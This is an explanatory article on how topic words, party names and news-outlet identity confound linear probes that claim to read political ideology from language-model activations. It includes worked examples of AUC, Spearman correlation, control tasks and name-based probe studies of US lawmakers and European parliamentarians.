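# Topic Words and Party Names as Confounds in Political Ideology Probes

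## What is a political ideology probe meant to measure?

A political ideology probe is a small statistical model that predicts a political label, such as "Republican" or a position between left and right, from the internal state of a large language model. Researchers build these probes to find out whether a language model represents politics as it processes text, and to monitor or change the slant of what it writes. But political text contains many clues to its author's side that have little to do with the position it takes, such as a mention of the border, a senator's name or the byline of a well-known outlet. A probe can get its labels right from these clues alone. Statisticians call such a clue a confound, meaning a feature that correlates with the label in the data and lets a model succeed without detecting the property it is supposed to detect.

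### Activations, layers and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes a shared channel called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and another block transforms each token's numbers separately. At any depth, the stream holds the token's original numbers plus everything the layers have added so far.

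An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) uses activations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model, for a probe trained on tweets from members of the US Congress. The model has 32 layers and produces 4,096 numbers per token at each one. Researchers can also record the output of single attention heads. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) does this with prompts built around lawmakers' names. One of the models it uses, Llama-2-7b-chat, has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, so one probe per head makes 1,024 probes.

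To train a probe, researchers feed a set of texts to the language model, whose own parameters stay fixed, and record the activations, often at the last token, where the model has the whole text behind it. They attach a label to each recorded activation. Then they fit a weight vector, with one weight for every number in the activation, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the label. Last, they apply the finished weights to cases they kept out of the training. In a linear probe the calculation is only this:

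score = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Here h is the activation, w is the weight vector, and d is the length of both. Many probes also add a constant. For example, an activation of (2, −1, 0.5) and weights of (0.4, 0.1, −0.2) give a score of 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6. If the labels run from −1 for liberal to 1 for conservative, this score is fairly conservative.

The fitting method depends on the label. For a numerical score, Kim and colleagues used ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. For a two-way label such as party, Tam used logistic regression, which converts the weighted sum into a probability. In both cases, the weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's score measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

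Researchers prefer linear probes partly because such simple models can compute little on their own. A more flexible probe may reach the right label by computing it from unrelated features. Barez and colleagues warn that this result would show only that the property can be computed from the activation, which is weaker than showing that the model encodes it.

### AUC and Spearman correlation

The usual measure of success for party labels is AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random Republican text above a random Democratic one. Suppose two Republican tweets score 0.9 and 0.4, and two Democratic tweets score 0.6 and 0.1. The Republican tweet scores higher in three of the four Republican-Democratic pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

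Accuracy, the share of texts labeled correctly, requires a cut-off between the parties, while AUC does not. Tweets without partisan content seem to lower both. Tam argues that they lower only accuracy, because the probe can place them near the boundary. But AUC also counts pairs made up of a neutral Republican tweet and a neutral Democratic tweet, and the probe can order those only by chance.

Where the label is a number, researchers usually report a Spearman correlation. They rank the held-out lawmakers once by their true scores and once by the probe's scores, and measure how far the two orders agree, from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. Without ties the formula is

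ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is now the gap between a lawmaker's two ranks and n is the number of lawmakers. If a probe orders four lawmakers correctly except that it swaps the middle two, the squared gaps add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Only order counts, so cubing every score would change nothing.

In a legislature with two well-separated parties, a probe can reach a high Spearman correlation without telling moderates from radicals within either party. Suppose the parties are the same size and every member of one is to the left of every member of the other. A probe that detected only party, and ordered the members of each party at random, would still reach about 0.75 on average. If it gave all members of a party the same score, it would reach about 0.87 under the usual treatment of ties.

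### Party, position, stance and topic

That calculation separates two properties that people discussing "political ideology" tend to conflate: an author's party and their place on a left-right scale. The text itself also has a topic and a stance, which is a position for or against something. Kim and colleagues concede that "political perspective" is ambiguous, and they use it to mean a place on the liberal-conservative axis of American politics.

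In the sentence "Congress should reject the bill to expand background checks for gun purchases," the topic is gun policy and the stance is opposition to the bill, which is the conservative position in the United States. Most readers would guess that a Republican wrote it, and they would usually be right, but a Democrat can take the same position. *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress* (Fowler and Lewis, 2026) cites the case of Jared Golden, the only Democrat to vote against such a bill. By its estimates, he was also the most moderate Democrat in the House of Representatives in the 117th Congress.

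If the sentence were Golden's, three different labels would be correct. It would be "Democratic" based on his party, near the middle of the scale based on his voting record, and conservative based on a reader's judgment of its stance.

Replacing "reject" with "pass" reverses the stance but leaves the topic and nearly all of the words the same. A probe that responds to stance has to give the two sentences clearly different scores. A probe that responds only to the topic, or one that has somehow identified the author, would score them alike.

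### Where the labels come from

Few datasets contain a human judgement of every text's stance. Researchers mostly rely on partisan labels based on the author's party, voting record or outlet, because these labels already exist and cover thousands of texts at no cost.

Party membership is the simplest target for a probe. It is public, and a dataset labelled by party applies it to everything a person writes, whether or not the text is political. Tam gives the example of Rand Paul, a Republican senator who tweets "Happy Festivus" every December. The tweet has no partisan signal, but such a dataset would still label it Republican.

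DW-NOMINATE gives a finer grading. It is a score from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) that political scientists estimate from the roll-call votes of US lawmakers. Everson, Valelly and colleagues (2016), in *NOMINATE and American Political Development*, explain the idea with a lawmaker who wants to spend $300 billion on defence. That lawmaker likes $250 billion less and $200 billion less still, and is equally put off as the sum climbs to $400 billion and beyond. The preferred outcome is the lawmaker's ideal point. On any bill, the model compares the distance from the ideal point to the outcome of a yes vote (d_yea) with the distance to the outcome of a no vote (d_nay). In one dimension the probability of a yes vote is

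P(yea) = Φ( β · [exp(−½a²d_yea²) − exp(−½a²d_nay²)] )

where β and a are constants and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. When the two outcomes are equally far away, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. The closer the yes outcome is by comparison, the nearer the probability comes to 1.

Researchers can't observe ideal points directly, so they estimate them from votes. Everson and colleagues show that with three lawmakers and two votes, a person can do this by hand, moving names and bills along a line until the arrangement fits. For a whole Congress, software searches for the positions that make the recorded votes most probable. It uses almost every roll call, leaving out those where less than 2.5 percent voted on the losing side. Similar scores exist for other legislatures. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language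 Models*, used scores based on European Parliament votes.

A DW-NOMINATE score summarizes one legislator's voting. According to *About the project*, a page from Voteview, the academic project that publishes the scores, the distance between two legislators on its map shows how similar their voting records are. The calculation doesn't use anything a legislator has said or written. The score is also a limited measure of personal belief, because parties put pressure on votes. For that reason, *Do the coordinates represent ideology?*, an entry in the documentation of a DW-NOMINATE software package, treats "ideal point" as a more neutral name than "ideology score".

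Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is an example of a legislator whose score does not match her stated positions. She supports the Green New Deal, reparations for slavery and the abolition of the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Yet Voteview ranked her only 29th most liberal among the 56 Democrats who were new to the House in the 116th Congress, at −0.330. On several votes she had broken with nearly all of her party, apparently in protest, and voted the same way as the Republicans. The model treats a protest vote from the left the same as a conservative vote, so it moved her towards the centre. Fowler and Lewis built an alternative that allows for protest votes. In the 117th Congress, a standard vote-based model (a close relative of NOMINATE) had placed the six members of the "Squad", the progressive group to which she belongs, between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House. Under the alternative,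 they took six of the top seven places. The correction was smaller under NOMINATE's own assumptions, and Fowler and Lewis expect modest effects in most applications. Still, a probe's label can be wrong even for a well-known person whose speeches are unambiguous.

Some organisations rate news outlets by reading their output. According to Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology FAQs*, politically balanced groups of at least three analysts rate individual articles, and the company combines these ratings into one score for the outlet. At AllSides, six reviewers from the left, centre and right examine a sample of headlines and articles from an outlet's homepage. Both methods start from texts, which is an advantage over voting records. The problem arises when a researcher assigns the outlet's overall score to a single article, or to a prompt that contains only the outlet's name.

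In a reply published by Poynter (2023), Ad Fontes explained that its analysts had found little bias in most of the Wall Street Journal articles they rated, but that several others had a strong right-wing bias, which moved the newspaper's score to the right of centre. Giving that score to every Journal article would therefore mislabel most of them. A score near the middle is also ambiguous. According to Ad Fontes Media's *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (2021), an article can land there by being centrist, showing little bias or presenting an even-handed debate. Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating service, asks researchers to use its data within the "intended source-level scope".

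### What users want, and what a decodable label can give them

Kim and colleagues want to use ideology probes to monitor a model's political slant token by token as it writes an essay. Other researchers want to compare one model with another, or American politics with European politics inside the same model. Many also want to adjust the slant. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, combines probes on attention heads with changes to the model's activations as it writes, in several languages.

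A probe used for monitoring nearly always needs to measure stance. A user who asks about background checks wants to know whether the answer leans for or against them, and a score that only reflects how much Republicans like to discuss guns doesn't help. Comparisons also require a measure of stance, on a scale that means the same thing across topics. Otherwise, if two models write about different issues, a gap between their scores may reflect only the choice of subject.

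Adjustment also requires the model to use the information that the probe detects. A successful probe shows that a label is decodable, meaning that a simple calculation can recover it from the activations, but not that the label influences what the model writes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that this gap arises because researchers train the probe after the language model, and the model's own task plays no part in training the probe. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also distinguishes information that is available in an activation from information that has a causal role.

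Barez and colleagues note that a probe can recover information the model doesn't use, because an activation may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer draws on. While summarising a gun bill, a model might register the sponsoring senator's party, and a probe could recover it even if it had no effect on the summary. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing the probe's direction from the activation and checking whether the output changes. Even then, an unchanged output is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, since the model may also carry it elsewhere.

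Whether a model uses the information a probe detects matters more for some purposes than for others. Barez and colleagues accept that a monitor can be useful even if the model never acts on that information, as long as the information reliably indicates what is being monitored. An ideology probe trained on party labels may fail this condition whether or not the model uses the information, because the probe could be detecting the speaker or the topic instead of ideology.

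## How can a probe score well without detecting stance?

A probe is trained only to predict party labels, and clues other than stance may predict them just as well. Members of the two parties tend to write about different issues, so the topic of a text is a clue to its author's party. They often attack their opponents by name. They also use different words for the same thing. In the debate over privatising Social Security, the US public pension system, Democrats typically spoke of "private accounts" and Republicans of "personal accounts", as Yan, Das and colleagues note in *The Congressional Classification Challenge*.

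Suppose, to keep things simple, that an activation stores the topic, the named party and the stance along three separate directions. The probe's weighted sum then reduces to

score = a·topic + b·name + c·stance

and training sets a, b and c. If topic and name predict the labels well, the score can be accurate even when c is zero.

### A worked example

In an invented set of 1,000 texts, Democrats wrote half and Republicans wrote the other half. Of the 500 Democratic texts, 400 are about climate and 100 are about the border. The numbers are reversed for the Republican texts. A probe that labels every climate text Democratic and every border text Republican gets 800 texts right, or 80%.

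Now suppose 30% of the texts name the opposing party, equally often on both topics, and no text names its author's own party. A text that names the Republicans is then always by a Democrat. A probe that uses the party name whenever one appears gets all 300 of these texts right. It uses topic for the other 700 and gets 560 right, for a total of 860, or 86%.

Researchers could mask the names in the test texts by replacing them with a neutral placeholder, or balance the topics so that each party contributes equally to each issue.

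| Test texts | Probe using topic only | Probe using names first, then topic |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% | 86% |
| Names masked | 80% | 80% |
| Topics balanced | 50% | 65% |
| Names masked and topics balanced | 50% | 50% |

The 65% comes from the 300 texts with names plus half of the remaining 700. Masking alone leaves a score of 80%, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence of stance, although neither probe uses stance.

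The fitting procedure favours these clues because each one lowers the error it is minimising. Logistic regression charges the probe −ln(p) for each text, where p is the probability it gave to the correct party. With no information, p is one half and the average charge is 0.69. Using topic, the probe can give the likelier party a probability of 0.8, and the average falls to

−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

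Names remove nearly all of the charge on 30% of the texts and bring the average down to about 0.35.

### When stance alone would be enough

A probe can use features other than stance even when the activations contain a perfectly clear signal of stance. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a linear probe trained to leave the widest possible margin around its boundary will, under certain assumptions, give some weight to features other than the concept it is meant to detect. They assume that the concept and the other features occupy separate coordinates, that the concept alone separates the two labels without error, and that the other features point to the correct label for the cases closest to the boundary.

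Suppose stance runs from −3 (liberal) to 3 (conservative), and topic is 1 for the border and −1 for climate. The training set contains mild Republican texts on the border (stance 1, topic 1) and forceful Republican texts on climate (stance 3, topic −1). The Democratic texts have the same values with both signs reversed. A probe that uses stance alone classifies every text correctly, and the closest texts are 1 unit from its boundary. If the probe weights stance and topic equally, every text is √2 (about 1.41) units away. That is the widest possible margin, so training selects the mixed probe. This probe gives a mild Republican text on climate (stance 1, topic −1) a score of zero and labels any milder Republican text on climate Democratic.

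Logistic regression approaches the same solution when the labels are perfectly separable and training goes on long enough. Labels on real political texts are rarely perfectly separable, and most probes penalize large weights, so the theorem does not carry over directly. But where stance does not separate the labels perfectly, using the other clues improves the probe's accuracy as well as its margin. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that, in practice, linear concept probes often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predicted the concept but were not causally necessary for it.

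### What random test sets hide

Researchers normally test a probe on texts that they set aside at random. This reveals whether the probe has merely fitted accidents of its training texts, but not whether it relies on topic, because the test texts have the same mix of topics as the training texts. If a researcher sets aside 200 of the invented texts, about 80 of the 100 Democratic ones will again be about climate, and the topic-only probe will again score about 80%. Cross-validation, which repeats the test with different random samples, will also give about 80%, and a larger dataset will only make that estimate more precise.

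In news articles, the outlet can be a confound in the same way as the topic. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) uses 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, each article with its own AllSides rating. Only 1,080 articles, about 3%, had a different rating from their outlet's. So a classifier that recognised the outlet from its house style and returned that outlet's usual rating would be right about 97% of the time without assessing the leaning of the article itself.

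To expose classifiers' reliance on identifying the outlet, Baly and colleagues trained them on two different sets of articles and tested them on the same 1,200 articles from 12 outlets. One training set included other articles from those outlets, as a random split would, and the other excluded the outlets completely. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way failed when the outlets were missing from the training set. These were text classifiers, not probes, but training a probe on activations from the same articles would also reward it for identifying the outlet.

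A source's name can change a language model's answer. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025) asked models to classify YouTube videos by title, with and without the name of the channel. One title was "Is capitalism actually broken?", which the study counts as liberal. When told that the video came from TED-Ed, an educational channel, the model reclassified it as neutral. Activations therefore probably carry information about the source, but this result comes from answers to prompts and doesn't show that any particular probe depends on that information.

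### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Activations contain so many numbers that a probe might be able to fit any labels, so a common safeguard is to train a second probe on scrambled labels. Kim and colleagues randomly reassigned the DW-NOMINATE scores among their lawmakers and retrained the probes. The correlation fell from about 0.85 to about 0.15, which they treat as chance. It is presumably above zero because the best of many attention heads will do fairly well by luck.

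A shuffled-label control can't rule out confounds, because shuffling breaks the link between the label and everything else, including topic and party names. In the worked example, the topic-only probe scores 80% on the real labels and would score about 50% on shuffled ones, so it would pass the control by 30 points using topic alone.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a more demanding version. They studied probes that identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

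selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored about the same on the real task (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, since much of it could come from the network's own capacity to memorise.

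For an ideology probe, high selectivity is evidence that the activations contain something systematically related to the label, which could be topic rather than stance. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far, for this kind of probe, in taking it to indicate that the representation encodes the target property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises even the original use of selectivity. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model for the task is "a pure memorizer". Performance on such a task indicates little beyond how well a probe can memorise.

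Control tasks are more informative when researchers build them around a suspected confound. For example, Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes on two ELMo layers. The probe on the first layer was slightly more accurate than the one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that the first-layer probe was partly using word identity, which is easier to recover from that layer. They had grounds to suspect this because the labels in their control task depended on word identity.

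*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so position is a confound. To control for it, the researchers shuffled the real labels only among activations at the same position. A probe that detected only position would score as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. All 50 of the study's main probes scored higher on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

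An ideology researcher could do the same by shuffling party labels only among texts on the same topic. In the worked example, each topic would keep its 80-20 split, so the topic-only probe would score 80% on both sets of labels and its selectivity would be zero. The probe that also uses names would still show a gain of 6 points, because the shuffle breaks the link between names and labels. Shuffling only among texts that share a topic and a named party would remove that gain too. The method works only for confounds that the researcher can identify and label.

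### Linear and non-linear probes

Kim and colleagues also compared their linear probes with small neural networks. The best correlations for the linear probes and the neural networks, respectively, were 0.854 and 0.855 in Llama-2, 0.861 and 0.872 in Vicuna, and 0.846 and 0.838 in Mistral. They conclude that the models represent political ideology linearly.

The comparison addresses how simple a calculation can recover the label, which is why Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, favour simple probes. But a confound can be just as simple to recover as the property of interest. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that found linear representations of topic. If a probe detects topic, and topic is represented linearly in the activations, a non-linear probe will do no better, and the result will look the same as Kim and colleagues' result.

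### A baseline from word counts

A bag-of-words model uses only the number of times each word occurs in a text, not word order. Training and testing one on the same split as the probe shows how much of the probe's score can be achieved from vocabulary alone.

Yan and colleagues gathered speeches from the US Congress, articles from the left-leaning website Salon and the right-leaning website Townhall, and entries from two politically opposed online encyclopedias. They counted pairs of adjacent words, gave more weight to pairs that were rare in the collection, and fitted a logistic regression. The AUC was 0.83 for the speeches, 0.92 for the articles and 0.85 for the encyclopedias. They had first removed very common words, and standard lists of such words usually include "not" and "against", two of the plainest markers of stance. When they trained this model on one collection and tested it on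 another, the AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.67, which suggests that much of what predicted the label was specific to the collection.

Tam's probe on tweets by members of Congress reached a cross-validated AUC of 0.935. Judging that score requires a word-count baseline on the same tweets. The figures from Yan and colleagues can't serve as one, because they come from speeches and articles, which are much longer than tweets. Tam does report that probes on the model's earliest layers reached only 0.53 to 0.70, and suggests that these layers capture little beyond surface wording. But those low scores don't show that a tweet's vocabulary is a poor guide to party, because the probes used the activation at the last token, which in the earliest layers contains little information from the rest of the tweet.

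A strong baseline also doesn't prove that topic is responsible, because some vocabulary, such as "pro-life", expresses a stance. Yan and colleagues sorted their texts into 40 topics and trained a separate classifier for each. The AUC ranged from 0.96 for a topic centred on economic policy to 0.68 for one that featured Sarah Palin, the former Republican vice-presidential candidate. Vocabulary therefore predicts party even among texts on roughly the same subject. But abortion, on which the parties are sharply opposed, was among the five least predictable topics, at 0.74. If the word pairs had mainly reflected stance, abortion would probably have been among the most predictable.

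A probe may also beat the baseline by a wide margin. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which studied a non-political task, found that a classifier based on word statistics did significantly worse than an activation probe on the evaluation datasets. Such a gap rules out vocabulary as the whole explanation, but not other confounds. A language model's activations can encode that a text is about immigration even when its topic words never occurred in the probe's training set, and they may encode an obscure congressman's party. A probe could use both kinds of information without detecting stance.

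The word-count baseline is most useful when individual words don't reveal the stance. "Reject" signals a conservative stance in a sentence about background checks for gun buyers and a liberal one in a sentence about a border wall, but a linear model of single-word counts has to give it the same weight in both. If both stances are equally common on every topic in the test set, such a model should score close to chance, and a probe's high score would be much harder to attribute to individual words.

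### Is topic choice itself ideological?

Some would object that topic is not a confound, because a party that talks constantly about the border is making a political claim that the border matters more than other problems. Research on the news media supports this objection. Baly and colleagues list over-reporting on a topic as a form of media bias, alongside omission and the selective use of facts. *Towards Corpus-Scale Discovery of Selection Biases in News Coverage* (2023) compared what news sources chose to report about pairs of people or countries. For some topics, these choices closely followed the left-right divide, though the study also found counterexamples.

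The objection holds when the aim is to describe people or organisations that choose their own subjects. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) defines the partisanship of congressional speech as how easily an observer could infer a speaker's party from a single utterance. By that measure, partisanship was low and fairly constant from 1873 until the early 1990s, when it rose sharply. Under this definition, a speaker's choice of subject is part of partisanship, so a probe should be able to use it. A probe meant only to guess who wrote a text can use it too.

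Inferring ideology from topic fails when someone else chooses the subject. A chatbot that answers a question about the border hasn't given the border priority over climate, so a conservative score based on the topic reflects only the user's question. Someone else also chooses the subject in most monitoring and in any comparison of two models on the same prompts. A model's choice of topics is informative when, for example, a researcher asks it to name the most important problems facing the country. Even then, it would be better to report topic and stance separately, since a single score can't distinguish a model that often raises immigration from one that wants less of it.

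Partisan language also seems to be a poor guide to how liberal or conservative a politician is. Yan and colleagues scored members of the House of Representatives by how Republican or Democratic their speeches sounded. These scores separated the parties well, but within each party they had little correlation with DW-NOMINATE. Scores based on press releases did no better, and within each party they barely agreed with the scores for the same members' speeches. Yan and colleagues think legislators use the two channels to reach different constituencies. If so, a member's choice of subjects and words depends partly on the audience, and a probe that relies on those choices could place the same politician differently depending on the kind of text.

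## What do probes built on politicians' and outlets' names show?

If every prompt in a dataset is identical except for one name, a probe can't use topic words or house style to predict the labels. Kim and colleagues built their training data this way. They wrote 552 prompts, one for each person who served in the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021) and one for the president. The prompt for Kamala Harris asks the model to generate a statement by her, describes her as "a politician in the United States", and starts the model's answer with "In 2019, Kamala Harris said that".

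The prompts don't mention any issue, so topic is not a confound here, but they don't contain a stance either. The probe uses the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any of the statement, so every difference between two activations comes from the name and whatever the model associates with it. Those associations may include the person's party, state, reputation and voting record, or the gender and ethnic background that the name suggests.

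### Training on lawmakers' names

Kim and colleagues trained a separate ridge probe for every attention head in three open models, Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna, each with about 7 billion parameters. They split the lawmakers at random into two halves, trained on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the two Spearman correlations between predictions and DW-NOMINATE scores. A probe could therefore do well only by using something that the language model already associated with, for example, the Republicans in both halves, since memorising the scores of the names in one half would not help with the other.

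The best head reached 0.854 in Llama-2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna, and many heads in the middle layers reached about 0.8. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised these to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885. Chance explains very little of this, since shuffled scores gave only about 0.15.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether probes could fit any systematic label by replacing each lawmaker's score y with sin(10y), which rises and falls several times between −1 and 1. The best heads reached about 0.55. Kim and colleagues describe this as poor, but it is still far above 0.15, and party could be the reason. A Democrat at −0.4 gets a score of 0.76, and a Republican at 0.5 gets −0.96. This change scrambles the order within each party but keeps many typical Democrats apart from typical Republicans, so a probe that detected only party would still do fairly well.

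Names are a strong clue to party for simpler models too. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of questions and answers from congressional hearings, includes a test in which BERT, an early language model, was trained further to predict a questioner's party. The researchers found only subtle differences between the parties' questions when names were removed, but accuracy rose to 92% when speakers' names were left in.

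### What party alone would score

The Spearman correlation of about 0.75 for a probe that detects only party, and orders each party's members at random, comes from dividing up the variation in the ranks. Put the lawmakers on a line from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), evenly spaced. The variance of their positions is 1/12. If the parties are equal in size and don't overlap, the average Democrat is at 1/4 and the average Republican at 3/4, and the variance between the parties is 1/16. That is three quarters of the total. The other quarter lies within the parties, and a probe gains from it only as far as it orders each party correctly:

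ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r

Here r is the average of the two within-party correlations. Solving for r gives 0.42 for the best head in Llama-2, 0.38 in Mistral and 0.44 in Vicuna. For the 32-head averages, it gives 0.48, 0.46 and 0.54. So a value as high as 0.854 is compatible with only a moderate ability to tell a centrist Democrat from a radical one.

These within-party figures are inferences from the published totals, because Kim and colleagues report correlations for all lawmakers together, not for each party. The formula also assumes that the probe separates the parties completely. If it placed the Republican above the Democrat in only 98% of pairs with one member of each party, party would contribute 0.72 instead of 0.75, and a total of 0.854 would imply a within-party correlation of about 0.48. The parties' relative sizes matter much less, since a 54–46 split would lower party's contribution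 only from 0.75 to 0.745.

Kim and colleagues also report R², the share of the variance in the scores that a probe's predictions account for, which was between 0.82 and 0.83 for the three models. R² is even less help in separating ideology from party. To illustrate with round numbers, if the party averages were −0.4 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15 inside each party, a lawmaker's party alone would account for 90% of the variance, more than the probes did.

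A within-party correlation of 0.42 would still be well above zero and needs an explanation. The favourable explanation is that the model may associate individual names with moderate or radical positions. But it could also associate some names more firmly than others with a party. Joe Manchin, a Democrat who often broke with his party, presumably appears in many texts alongside Republicans and their positions. A probe that detected only how strongly the model associates a name with the Democrats would correctly place him near the middle, even without a scale of political positions.

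A model's responses to obscure lawmakers may depend partly on their names. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared politicians by how similarly models responded to them. Politicians did not group consistently by political alignment. Some clustered by nationality, and pairs with the same first name were often more alike than members of the same party. The researchers suggest that a model relies on associations with the name when it has little specific information about the person. The study examined outputs, not activations, but the same effect could influence a probe trained on hundreds of little-known representatives.

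Language models can contain a lot of information about differences within parties. In *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, O'Hagan and Schein (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to give every member of the 114th Senate a left-right score. The scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.97 overall, and at 0.83 and 0.72 within the two parties. O'Hagan and Schein note that the easy separation of the parties "substantially" drove the overall figure, and concede that readers may be unimpressed, since many texts in a model's training data directly link senators' names to their beliefs. The same party-by-party breakdown would be just as easy to compute for the probe study, which Schein also co-wrote and whose code is public.

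The problem also appears in multi-party systems. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) compared a language model's predictions for Swiss members of parliament with scores based on their votes. The overall correlation was 0.963, but the model placed the Social Democrats too far to the right and captured the differences among them less well than those within other blocs.

### From lawmakers to news outlets

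Kim and colleagues note that a model might have memorised DW-NOMINATE scores, which are public and probably in its training data. To test for something more general than memorised scores, they applied the probes trained on lawmakers to 400 popular news outlets without retraining. The labels were Ad Fontes Media's ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The average of the 32 best heads correlated with these ratings at 0.798 for Llama-2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. An appendix gives 0.765 for Llama-2, with no explanation of the difference.

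The direction the probes found separates Fox News from NBC as well as Republicans from Democrats. This is good evidence against memorisation of exact scores, because news outlets don't have DW-NOMINATE scores.

The outlet prompts, though, again differ only in the name. Each asks for a statement from "a news source in the United States" and starts the answer with the outlet's name and "reported that". The prompts contain no articles whose slant the probe could detect. Ad Fontes's analysts rated outlets by reading articles, but a probe could match those ratings using only the outlets' reputations.

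That reputation needn't be very detailed to produce these correlations. A ranking that correctly divided the outlets into a left half and a right half, then ordered each half at random, would correlate at 0.75 with the true order. Vicuna's result is below that, and Mistral's is barely above it. Dividing the outlets correctly into left, centre and right thirds would give 0.89, higher than any of the three results. The transfer therefore shows that the probes can detect a broad left-right association with names of different kinds, but not that they would classify a conservative article correctly if they couldn't identify its outlet.

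Transfer is much harder when a model has to work with text. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used speeches from Congress to train a regression that predicts DW-NOMINATE scores from pairs of adjacent words. On held-out congressional data the correlation was 0.849, almost the same as the best lawmaker probe's. On segments of television news that people had rated, it fell to 0.225. The comparison is inexact because single segments are harder to score than whole outlets, and a probe on activations may well transfer better than word pairs. But it shows that a model can do well on lawmakers and still do poorly on political text from elsewhere.

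Kim and colleagues also tried their Llama-2 probes on 411 political parties around the world, using prompts that named a party and its country. The labels came from the Manifesto Project, which places parties on a left-right scale. The correlation was 0.531 overall, 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. Each national correlation is based on a small number of parties. Many party names also indicate a position, so a probe could place a party called "Conservative" with little information about British politics.

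### Asking the model to reverse a name

In a Brown University thesis from April 2026, Nourji tested how much of the result depends on asking for political text. He repeated the original experiment with Llama-2 and two newer models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. He then gave the models the same politicians' names but asked them to reverse the characters of each name and output only the result. He trained new probes on these activations, with the politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores as labels. He also trained probes on 695 members of the European Parliament, using the original prompt with "the European Parliament" in place of "the United States". The table gives the Spearman correlation of the best head in each case.

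| Model | US lawmakers, political prompt | US lawmakers, letter reversal | European Parliament, political prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.854 | 0.771 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.881 | 0.682 | 0.667 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.458 |

Most of the correlation remains even though reversing letters requires no political knowledge and the prompt doesn't say that the name belongs to a politician. The models apparently retrieve political associations as soon as they process a familiar name, whether or not the task requires them.

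Information about party alone would be enough to produce the letter-reversal scores. For Llama-2, the formula gives a within-party correlation of just 0.08. The other two scores are below 0.75, so those probes must have put some Democrats above Republicans, unless they reversed the order within each party. A probe that put the Republican above the Democrat in 95% of mixed pairs, but had no information about differences within parties, would score about 0.68.

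The gap between the two US columns may mean that the political framing adds something beyond recognition of the name. All 552 political prompts contain the same framing, so it can't by itself distinguish one lawmaker from another. It can only lead the model to retrieve more information about each of them. The gap may also exaggerate the effect of the political framing. At the end of the letter-reversal prompt, the model is about to write a string of letters, and it may need less biographical information than when it is about to quote someone.

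### European politicians

The European results fit the idea that these probes depend on recognising people. Nourji used the European Parliament that sat from 1999 to 2004, whose members came from 15 countries. The best heads reached between 0.798 and 0.874 for the Congresses of roughly the same years, so the parliament's age is not the main reason for the low scores.

Nourji suggests instead that European members appear less often in English-language training data, that much of the text about them is in other languages, and that their left-right scale may not match the American one. He could not separate these explanations. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) supports the idea that recognition is part of the problem. Language models playing individual members behaved noticeably differently when the prompt added details such as party and country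 to the name. The researchers conclude that a name alone is not always enough for a model to identify the right person.

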